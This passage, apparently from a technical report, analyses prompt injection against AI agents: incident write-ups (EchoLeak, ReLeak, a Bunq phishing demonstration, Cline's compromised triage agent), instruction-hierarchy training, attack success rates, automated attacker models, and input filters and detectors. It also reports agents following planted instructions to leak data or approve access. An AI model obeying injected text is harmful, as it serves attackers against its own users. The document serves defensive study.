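for every *t* and every such pair. The decision may depend on what the outsider's text means, so a model is free to refuse a harmful request. It may not depend on spelling, encoding or meaningless extra characters.

The argument combines three results:

1. **The model can't identify the source of text perfectly.** Suppose an observer sees one internal vector and guesses whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − *TV*), where *TV* measures how far apart the two distributions of vectors are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so a *TV* of 0.9 means an error rate of at least 5%. Because trusted and untrusted text share words, their starting vectors overlap. For vectors deeper in the model, Pant and colleagues assume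 that some overlap remains.
2. **Outside text enters the decision.** This follows from the two sums above. If the untrusted tokens have any weight at all, they take part in the computation that produces the tool call.
3. **Training covers too few cases.** People can write the same message in endlessly many ways, and training can include only a finite number of them. Correct behaviour on those doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

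The theorem applies to models that process all text together, have no built-in barrier between sources, and make their control decisions in that same computation. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence that works only inside such a model can guarantee the property for all inputs.

### Where the proof falls short

The last step of the proof doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Pant and colleagues show that training can't guarantee equal decisions for some untested text, and then infer that the decisions for that text do differ. The decisions could still be equal without a guarantee. A child who has practised a few hundred sums may add every later pair of numbers correctly, although the practice doesn't guarantee it.

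The premises even allow a model that has the property. Suppose a model reads emails to draft replies, but its choice of tool happens to depend only on the trusted text. Rewording an email never changes which tool it chooses, yet the model meets the theorem's requirements, because outside text enters the shared computation and finite training produced the weights. Two further assumptions in the paper would probably exclude such a model, but Pant and colleagues state that the main result doesn't need them.

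It is still true, more narrowly, that finite training alone can't certify what a model will do with texts outside the training set. This is one reason why the buyer can't establish that the seller's agent behaves acceptably for every *z*. But the same limit applies to any learned system, including one with separate channels for instructions and data. It also doesn't rule out a mathematical proof about one finished set of weights. If somebody found a way to produce such a proof for a large model, attestation would become much more valuable, because the buyer could use the hash to check that the proof applied to the model they were dealing with.

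The definition also fits prompt injection poorly. A model that obeys every instruction in every email, in any language or encoding, satisfies it, because texts with the same meaning always lead that model to the same action. Yet anyone who can email the model can hijack it. The definition also demands exactly equal probabilities, so a model violates it by being very slightly more likely to decline an honest enquiry when the formatting is odd, even though no attacker gains anything from this. The buyer needs the agent's actions to stay within the acceptable set *G*(*u*), and satisfying Semantic-Faithful Control is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

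The paper's measurements don't settle the matter either. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, Pant and colleagues compared the internal vectors for system prompts with those for users' messages. On a scale where 0 means identical, the gap grew from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 in an early layer, then shrank to 0.76 in the last. They take this as evidence that the model can't sustain the separation. However, system prompts and users' messages also differ in subject and style, so the figures don't isolate the effect of who wrote the text. In a separate test, Pant and colleagues tried five injections on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused all five. The injected text changed the length and tone of the answers, but the researchers concede that this doesn't strictly violate their property.

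Their best evidence dates from 2023, when Zou and colleagues found apparently meaningless strings of characters that made several safety-trained models comply with requests they would otherwise have refused. This shows that the property fails in real models, though not that it must fail in every possible model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* more defensibly conjectures, based on the record of broken defences, that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

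Pant and colleagues also exempt several designs from the theorem, including models that encode trusted and untrusted text separately, models whose attention structurally blocks outside text from control decisions, and systems in which a mechanism outside the model authorises each tool call. They count ASIDE, a 2025 design that gives instruction and data tokens different vectors from the first layer onward, as the kind of separation they call for. That seems too generous. Although an attacker can't forge the label ASIDE gives the model, the data still enters the decision through attention, and training still determines how the model responds to it. The second and third results would apply to ASIDE much as they do to other models.

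A mechanism outside the model avoids the theorem more convincingly, because the model's output is only a request for an action. It also suits attestation, because it can be ordinary code that the buyer's engineers review and whose hash they approve.

### Three kinds of harmful input

An outsider's text can cause harm even when the model doesn't confuse data with instructions. A useful comparison for the agent is a perfect reader, who understands every text, knows who wrote each part and takes orders only from people entitled to give them. But this reader has no special knowledge of the facts, so they can't tell whether a plausible statement is true.

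An embedded instruction like the one in the stranger's email would not mislead this reader, who would understand that a stranger wants the buyer's schedule and would decline to send it. An agent is hijacked if it sends the schedule.

Some adversarial inputs, such as the strings that Zou and colleagues found, contain no readable instruction. A perfect reader would ignore such a meaningless string, so an agent that it steers toward an attacker's goal is also hijacked. The published strings, though, were mostly used by people who added them to their own requests to get past a model's refusals, not to take over somebody else's agent. For the seller, the practical difference from an embedded instruction is that a person who reads the email afterwards may not be able to tell what it was meant to do.

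An attacker can also mislead an agent with false data alone. Suppose a fraudster sends the seller's agent a change-of-address notice in a real customer's name, and the agent ships the next order to the fraudster. The notice contains no command to the model, and the agent handled it as its owner wants such notices handled. A perfect reader with the same information would have made the same mistake. It is clearer to call this agent deceived than hijacked, although it literally fits the description "an agent whose actions serve an attacker". Dongol's reference agent, which never follows instructions in untrusted content, provides a workable test. An agent is hijacked if the attacker got it to do something the reference agent would never have done.

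Deception needs different remedies, because a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still ship the order. The owner has to tell the agent to confirm address changes through a second channel, or not to accept them by email.

Some cases are borderline. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents with automated attacks, includes a case in which an agent found an access key in a comment from an untrusted source and added it to the user's account, giving the attacker lasting access to the user's private code. A perfect reader would have known that the key came from a stranger, so this agent was hijacked, even if the comment contained no order. In another test, the user asks the agent to complete any pending onboarding tasks recorded in a workplace chat system, where the attacker has planted a false record. The user told the agent to act on such records, so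 much of the fault lies with the request.

All three kinds arrive in *z*, so none of them need affect an attestation.

### EchoLeak and three cases from 2026

The incident reports behind the following table don't discuss attestation. The last column is an inference from what each attack altered.

| Case | Channel | Permission used | Consequence | Would attestation of the victim have changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
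| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Email from an outsider | Reading the user's emails and files | Internal data could leak; no known victims | No |
| ReLeak, the same product (2026) | Email from an outsider | Reading work emails, chats and files | Internal data could leak; no known victims | Probably not |
| Bunq's banking assistant (2026) | Description of a €0.02 transfer | Reading transactions and answering in the bank's app | Phishing message in the bank's own app, in a demonstration | No |
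| Cline's issue-sorting agent (2026) | Public report on GitHub | Running commands | Unauthorised software release, live for about eight hours | Not for the agent; possibly for the release system |

EchoLeak is the best documented of these. The firm Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, a month before the details became public (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The user didn't have to open the attacker's email, but had to ask Copilot an ordinary question that led it to retrieve the email. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, but its permission to read and the way the user's software displayed its answers were enough for the attack to work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database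 at 7.5.

Similar flaws in Copilot have appeared before and since. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one that became known in February 2024 and that Microsoft fixed that July. It still required the user to click a link. In December 2026, researchers at Cato AI Labs published three more under the name ReLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that none required the user to open the email and that Microsoft had patched all three between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knows of no real attacks that used ReLeak, although the headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) calls it a campaign.

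Microsoft fixed all of these flaws, but Copilot still reads strangers' emails alongside private files because it is designed to. Like EchoLeak, the ReLeak attacks probably changed nothing that a measurement covers.

The Bunq case shows how a claim about attestation can go wrong. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report a controlled test by their security company, Blue41, which sent two cents to a customer's account with a crafted description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it displayed a phishing message that looked like the bank asking the customer to log in again. The assistant's guardrails missed the description, which looked much like ordinary transaction data. The test stopped once the message was displayed, and Blue41 later confirmed that the bank's fixes worked.

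*Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026), a slide deck for a conference on confidential computing, calls this attack "impossible" in its proposed design because the path by which context reaches the agent is "attested and sealed". But sealing the path only stops people from altering text on the way. The payer wrote the description in the field meant for payers' descriptions, and a sealed path would have delivered it to the model intact. An appendix correctly states that attestation doesn't stop a legitimate, attested agent from being prompt-injected, and recommends adding fixed rules on what the agent may do.

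An agent's exposure to outside text led to an unauthorised release at Cline, which makes a coding assistant. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that in December 2025 the company set up an agent to sort reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine that hosted it. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, warned the company on 1 January that an injected instruction could eventually expose the credentials Cline used to publish software. Cline didn't act until Khan published the flaw on 9 February. It removed the agent within half an hour, but deleted the wrong credential and left an exposed one active.

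On 17 February, somebody used that credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated program. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he had tested the flaw only on a copy of Cline's repository.

The sorting agent would have attested correctly even while it read a malicious report, because the attack didn't need to change its model or settings. Attestation might have detected an intruder who moved from the agent to the release system, if the intruder had to alter files there and the measurement was broad enough to cover them.

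People who installed the release could also have compared hashes. GitLab's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) reports that the main program was identical to the previous version's and that only a file of installation settings had changed, so a check of the main program alone would have passed. A hash of the whole package would have differed from the previous version's, but every legitimate update changes that hash too. Users would have needed an approved hash for the new version, obtained independently of the stolen credential.

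### Injection outside the laboratory

Most published injections are still demonstrations by researchers. Wang, Alam and colleagues classified 199 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Untrusted instructions were the most common cause, with 82 incidents. Prompt injections made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused real harm. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker, such as when an agent deleted the wrong database while doing an ordinary task.

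These figures are a reason not to treat prompt injection as the main cause of harm from agents so far. But they probably understate the harm from prompt injection, because they come from public reports. A company notices when an agent deletes its database, but it may never learn that an agent sent a confidential file to a stranger.

Attackers are trying to redirect agents through websites and emails. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described real phishing emails, found by the firm Barracuda, that carried hidden instructions for AI assistants.

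An agent can't assume that text from an established company is safe. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud used prompts to seek local data and operating instructions from AI agents, as a measure against abuse of its services. The company said in December that it would stop.

Attestation offers more help against another danger in the simulations by Wang, Alam and colleagues. In 13 simulations the cause was an untrusted component, meaning a tool or software package that was malicious from the start or had changed after somebody approved it. The five models did the reported harm in 49% to 73% of these runs, far more often than with injected instructions. If the component changed after approval, a measurement covering the agent's tools would no longer match, and the buyer could refuse to send the schedule.

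## Instruction hierarchies and how well models keep to them

AI laboratories now train their models directly to respect the labels in a context window by teaching them an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions to follow when instructions conflict. If the seller's model had always followed such a ranking, it would have read the stranger's email and carried on with its quotations. Models follow the ranking much better than they did in 2024, but a persistent attacker can still often get them to break it.

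### The ranking

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the idea in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They argued that models often gave a developer's instructions no more priority than a stranger's text, and they trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to do better. That version had three levels. OpenAI's newer training set, IH-Challenge, has four, which The Decoder lists as system over developer over user over tool. For the seller's agent they would look like this:

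| Level | Who writes at this level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The company that made the model | A ban on helping with fraud |
| Developer | The seller's engineers | An instruction to answer enquiries and prepare quotations |
| User | The seller's sales staff | A request to summarise the morning's enquiries |
| Tool | Anyone whose text a tool returns | An email, a web page, a row from the stock database |

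The names are a little confusing, because the seller's system prompt belongs at the developer level.

Users can still give instructions. If a salesperson asks for a quotation in French and the engineers said nothing about languages, the model should write it in French. It should decline only when the request conflicts with a higher-level instruction. Tool output, by contrast, has no authority by default under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should similarly treat instructions in emails, documents and search results as information, not as orders.

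This is simple enough when the agent has complete orders before it starts reading, but often it doesn't. The seller's engineers told the agent to deal with customers' requests, which arrive by email. One email might be from a customer who wants a quotation sent to a colleague, and another from a stranger who wants the buyer's schedule. Both arrive at the tool level, so the model can't tell them apart by rank alone. It has to judge which request falls within what the engineers asked for. Wang and colleagues call tasks like this context-dependent and found that existing benchmarks mostly leave them out. As a result, the benchmarks overstate how well defences work if they make the agent ignore what it reads.

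### Training on conflicts

A training example contains a planted conflict and some way to score the model's response. When a user tries to override the developer, the model can often just refuse. Injected instructions are harder to train against, because the agent has to ignore one part of an email and still use the rest. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe the main methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the developer records what the agent does when the data is clean, plants an injection in that data, and trains the model to take the same actions anyway.
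- In preference optimisation, the developer pairs a good response with a hijacked one, and training makes the good one more likely.
- In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself and receives a reward that depends on the outcome.

For reinforcement learning, let *T* be 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and let *H* be 1 if it carries out the attacker's task. The reward is then

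*r* = *T* × (1 − *H*)

Without *T*, an agent could earn full reward by refusing to do anything. Refusal could also distort test results, so He and colleagues report how often attacks succeed and how often the agent finishes its work, with and without an attack. The reward is rather crude, though, because an agent that ignores the injection but gives up halfway scores 0, the same as a hijacked agent, even though the two need different corrections.

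IH-Challenge uses reinforcement learning and, unlike the 2024 work, doesn't rely on language models to judge the answers. OpenAI compared GPT-5-Mini before and after this training. Its score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user and from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests on IH-Challenge's own test, though not on another. Its win rate in ordinary chat against an older model, o1, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a general preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI lists these results under the heading "No capability regressions", which fits the science and mathematics scores, which barely moved, but fits the chat and preference scores less well.

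People can't write enough attacks by hand to train against, so laboratories train models to write them. OpenAI's is called GPT-Red. OpenAI found that GPT-Red could hijack GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios unlike those in GPT-Red's training, compared with 13% for human testers. The company then trains new models to resist the attacks GPT-Red finds.

### Attack success rates in 2026

Early results were poor. GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, was trained on an instruction hierarchy, but the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that this training had little effect on common injections. In *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, Willison quotes Rehberger's conclusion that system instructions were "still not a security boundary".

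The figures have improved a lot since then. Most come from system cards, the safety reports that laboratories publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives two kinds of result for indirect injection. The first is measured per attempt, using attacks from GPT-Red. The second is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario, using 1,810 attacks selected from competitions that the security company Gray Swan held in 2026. The scenarios cover coding, computer use and other tools, and the attackers' goals include data theft and unauthorised payments.

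VentureBeat reports February results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment and one where the agent operates a graphical interface. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) quotes a later coding result from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June.

| Model | Test | How attempts count | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% |
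| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | One attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | At least one success in 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | Each attempt separately | 3.77% |
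| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | Each attempt separately | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 | 8.5% |

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that they use different benchmarks and publish different kinds of document, so this table is not a sound basis for ranking the companies. Comparisons within a single test are more informative.

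How well a model resists injection depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in the coding environment but failed more than one time in six with a graphical interface. Resistance also depends on where the attack comes from. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* puts GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate at about 0.05% when a user attacks directly, some 75 times lower than when the attack arrives in content that the agent reads. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.99% on OpenAI's tests of direct attacks. The top of the instruction hierarchy therefore now holds very well against OpenAI's own attacks, but the part that ranks the user above content the agent reads is weaker, and that part failed the buyer.

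I find the two pairs of GPT results the most telling, and they need only simple arithmetic.

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the failure rate fell 18-fold against GPT-Red but only about threefold against Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so some of the larger improvement is probably specific to that attacker. The threefold improvement is still real progress, and it is the better guide to how the model would perform against an attacker it wasn't trained on.

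How secure a model appears can depend heavily on who tests it. The security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one to record any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in saying so, but if it is right, anyone who relied on the other benchmarks would have concluded that nobody could hijack the model.

Tests that use a fixed list of attacks are particularly misleading. *PISmith* (2026) describes an attacker model, trained by reinforcement learning, that reached a 95% success rate against GPT-5-nano, a small model on which every fixed attack had failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past most of the published defences they tried by adapting their attacks to each one. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 14 use automated search, but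 most evaluations of defences still use hand-written templates.

### A larger training set and a weaker agent

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether training on more attacks helps more, and found that it doesn't always.

Researchers ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 practice tasks and saved every successful attack as training data. PISmith looked far better against Qwen3-4B, succeeding on 69% of the tasks and producing 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model on each tool's attacks and tested both copies against three attack methods that neither copy had seen in training. Two of these methods rewrote the attack repeatedly, making about 250 attempts per task.

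The table gives the result for whichever of the three methods did best, along with the share of 97 ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Model and training method | Hijacked after RL-Hammer set | Hijacked after PISmith set | Ordinary tasks: untrained, RL-Hammer, PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 62%, 55%, 61% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 62%, 49%, 54% |
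| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 40%, 30%, 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 40%, 15%, 16% |

The agent trained on the larger set was weaker in three of the four rows. However, only the first row has a gap of more than two tasks, and with 40 tasks even that gap could be partly due to chance. The tasks were also unusually hard. The researchers chose ones on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). Both agents were trained, so the comparison doesn't show that training made either of them worse than no training would have.

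The proposed explanation is more persuasive than the headline figure. An attack tool is rewarded for succeeding, so once it finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it with new wording. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in the text, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its own by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick, but not necessarily others.

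To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and condensed the descriptions into a list of basic techniques. They then measured how well the list accounted for a separate set of published attacks. For both tools, the score stopped rising early in the run, although the number of attacks kept growing. When they rewarded an attack tool for finding new techniques, the score on Qwen3-4B reached about 0.60, compared with about 0.20 for RL-Hammer.

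In the tests with repeated rewriting, attackers hijacked agents trained on the more varied attacks in at most 4 of the 40 tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks than the original. The researchers changed the training method as well as the attacks, so the added variety doesn't account for all of the improvement.

A relying party can learn little from the claim "trained against 7,000 successful attacks" alone. A low attack success rate can also mislead, because an agent that rarely completes any task is hard to hijack. Llama 3.1 8B looked fairly robust after supervised training, but the last column of the table shows that it had lost more than half of its ability to do ordinary work.

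### Two hundred attempts

Suppose that an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time and that the attacker makes 200 attempts. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An attacker can send the seller 200 emails as easily as one, so a success rate that looks negligible for a single email can give better than even odds that at least one works. At GPT-6 Astra's 0.21%, the same calculation gives a 34% chance.

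Real attempts aren't independent. Attacks on Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 17.8% per attempt, so independent attempts would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries, but in the test it took 200. This is probably because the 17.8% is an average across very different scenarios. In some, an attack succeeds almost at once, while in others the model resists for a very long time.

In an extreme case, 99 of 100 scenarios are immune and one gives way half the time. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but 200 attempts on a scenario picked at random now succeed only 1% of the time instead of 63%. Most deployments would be safe, but an attacker who made 200 attempts on the weak one would almost certainly succeed. The buyer can't tell from the average which kind of deployment the seller has.

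Other kinds of dependence favour the attacker. An attacker who can see how the agent responds learns from each failure, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. The attacker may also be able to rent the same model and practise on it in private. The seller would then see only the email that works, so limiting the number of messages from strangers would achieve little.

The formula therefore gives reason to distrust small percentages, but it shouldn't be used to predict break-ins. A success rate measured after many adaptive attempts, in a setting like the seller's, is much more useful to the buyer than a rate per attempt. Even zero successes in 200 independent attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

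### From the weight hash to the test result

The hierarchy is a learned tendency, and the weights file contains no explicit ranking. The inseparability argument gives some reason to doubt that training could ever make the model follow the ranking exactly. A matching hash therefore can't certify that the model will keep to the ranking, but the buyer can use it to identify which test results apply.

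In the earlier notation, *c* is the agent's code, *w* its weights and *k* its configuration. Let *A* be a population of attacks, and let *p*(*c*, *w*, *k*, *A*) be the chance that an attack drawn from it hijacks the agent. A test estimates *p* for the testers' attacks, while the buyer wants to know *p* for the attacks that strangers will send. Attestation can show that *c*, *w* and *k* are the same in both cases, but *A* is different, and no measurement of the seller's machine can show how much that changes *p*.

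Fixing *w* is still very useful, because a hash distinguishes models that fit the same description. He and colleagues' two copies of Qwen3-4B were trained from the same original by the same method, and a seller could truthfully describe either as hardened against thousands of injections. Yet attackers hijacked one on 11 tasks and the other on 19.

Product names don't identify a model's weights much better than descriptions do. OpenAI notes in the Astra card that its scores for earlier models may reflect later versions of those models, so one name can cover several sets of weights. New versions also come out quickly. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 on 9 June, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 on 1 September and the announcement of the next version, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), on 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out less than eleven weeks after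 the one for GPT-6 Astra. A buyer who reads a test report from the summer and deals with an agent in December is probably dealing with different weights. The hash helps only if whoever runs the test publishes the hash of the exact weights with the result.

Measuring the weights alone isn't enough, however. Results for the model called Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6% across the coding and graphical tests, and safeguards around the model lowered the highest figure to 57.1%. A buyer who checks only the model hash could apply the coding result to an agent that clicks through web pages, or assume that safeguards are on when the seller has switched them off. The measurement should also cover the code and configuration, and the test should have used the same code and configuration, or at least similar tools and a similar inbox.

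The buyer still has to assume that the results carry over to inputs nobody tried. The evidence for this is mixed. Astra's training carried over to Gray Swan's attacks to some extent, and He and colleagues trained on one set of tasks and found protection on another. But the improvement shrank from 18-fold to threefold when the attacks came from outside OpenAI, and GPT-5-nano resisted every fixed attack but failed against one that adapted. Good test results are therefore decent evidence that an agent will resist a stranger who copies an attack from the internet, but much weaker evidence that it will resist a competitor who badly wants the delivery schedule and has a month to work on getting it.

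### The rank of the buyer's own messages

The seller's model ranks whatever the buyer's agent sends, just as it ranks the stranger's email. If the buyer's agent sends the schedule with a request to keep it confidential, the weight the model gives that request depends on where the seller's code puts it in the model's input.

If the code presents the buyer's message as coming from a user, the request outranks anything in an email. The seller's engineers still outrank the buyer, so an instruction in the system prompt to share delivery dates with a haulage firm would override the buyer's request. If the message arrives through a tool, such as mail, the request has the same rank as the stranger's email. A model that kept perfectly to the hierarchy would treat it as information about what the buyer wants, with no duty to comply, so training the model to follow the hierarchy better wouldn't help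 the buyer in this case.

The buyer can get the protection it wants from a rule higher in the instruction hierarchy. If the seller writes in the system prompt that customers' documents must stay confidential, that rule has the developer's authority, and the model doesn't have to choose between the buyer's message and the stranger's.

Attestation helps more with this question than with most others about the hierarchy. Ordinary code decides which label each message gets, and the confidentiality rule is a sentence in the system prompt. A measurement can cover both, and the buyer's engineers can read both before they approve the hash. For example, they can confirm that a counterpart's messages enter at the user level and that no email can enter at that level. They still need to test whether the model respects the labels.

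The seller has good reason to refuse if the buyer asks for user rank. At that level the buyer's agent could give orders to the seller's agent, and those orders might originate in an email a stranger sent to the buyer's agent. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent on a browsing task found planted instructions on a message board to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. A seller that wants its agent to be as cautious as Astra will probably leave other companies' agents at the tool level, so the buyer should expect to have no authority over the seller's agent.

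## Input filters, and proof that a filter ran

The seller can also put a filter in front of the model to remove the harmful part of the stranger's email or block the email entirely. The filter is part of the agent's software, so a measurement can cover it, and the buyer could refuse to send the schedule to any agent without an approved filter.

### Sanitising natural language

Programmers have long sanitised the input to databases. In a database command, an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text, so the name O'Brien can break the command, and an attacker can use the same weakness to add commands. One fix is escaping, in which the software doubles the apostrophe and the database reads the pair as one ordinary character. This works because only a few known characters have a special meaning. It also preserves the data, since the database still stores the name as O'Brien.

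English has no list of words that turn a sentence into a command for a model. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) therefore treats sanitising input for language models as a trade-off between removing injected instructions and keeping what the user's task needs. The filter also can't rely on formatting to show where the injected part begins.

Hidden text is the easiest kind of injection to remove. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a filter for agencies that use a model to help assess grant applications, where an applicant might hide instructions in white text or in a file's metadata. The software reads every layer of the file, including comments and revision history, keeps only the visible text and section structure, and deletes invisible characters, so an honest applicant loses almost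 nothing. It also lists anything suspicious in a report for auditors.

Filters can similarly strip active content, such as scripts or images loaded from external servers. EchoLeak sent data out in an image's URL, and a filter that removed every external image from Copilot's answers would have blocked that route.

Neither measure affects an instruction written in visible text. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes rules for such text that need no second model. The rules delete forged labels, sentences that address the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed. The bank-account rule is unusual because it targets false data, but it would also delete an honest supplier's notice of new bank details. Another rule looks for the template that a public benchmark wraps around its attacks, which probably helps more on the benchmark than against real attackers.

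*PISanitizer* (2025) goes further and removes instructions of any kind. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 48% to 3% and raised the agent's score on its own tasks under attack from 0.40 to 0.67. But the filter harmed the agent's work in 13 cases, and in 11 of those the text contained a harmless instruction that the task depended on. This would be a serious problem for the seller, because a customer's request for a quotation is an instruction.

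Marking untrusted passages leaves all of the message's content in place. David C mentions Microsoft's finding that marking makes injection harder, but the effect of any label depends on what the model has learned.

The seller could also restrict who can write to the agent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* proposes that a model accept a document only if software has authenticated its origin, as with a bank statement fetched directly from the bank. A sales agent that read email only from registered customers would not have seen the stranger's message, but it would also miss enquiries from new customers. The survey adds that an authentic source can still deliver manipulated content.

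### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is usually a small model that scores each piece of text and flags any that scores above a threshold. It doesn't edit the message, so the seller's code has to block a flagged email entirely or pass it to a person.

Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. In 100,000 messages, it flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless messages. Only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged messages are attacks, and the 10 attacks it misses reach the model.

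In general, if *b* is the share of messages that are attacks, *q* the share of attacks caught and *e* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *bq* / (*bq* + (1 − *b*)*e*)

With *b* at 0.001 and *q* at 0.9, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the seller blocks eleven honest messages for every attack it stops. If a person reviews the alarms instead, they will find nearly all of them harmless and may stop reading them carefully.

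*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports the same effect in a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on a standard test. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and has a maximum of 1.) With 9 harmless messages for each attack, 89% of the detector's alarms were real, but with 999, only 7% were. The detector also flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts that touched on security. A simpler keyword and pattern filter caught only 3.5% of attacks in the standard test but flagged 23% of the harmless texts in a harder one. David C advises against blocking known phrases because attackers can reword them endlessly.

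Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the text that agents receive from their tools. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model, which produced tool results certain to be harmless. Liu then planted published attacks in the data and replayed the calls. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and code.

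The table shows four of the detectors. The false-alarm column uses each detector's default threshold. For the other columns, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
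| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard scores well on BIPIA but misses nearly every attack in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52% of those from its training data and 56% of the others. The form of the training text therefore mattered more than which attacks it contained, so sellers should test a detector on the output of their own mail tools.

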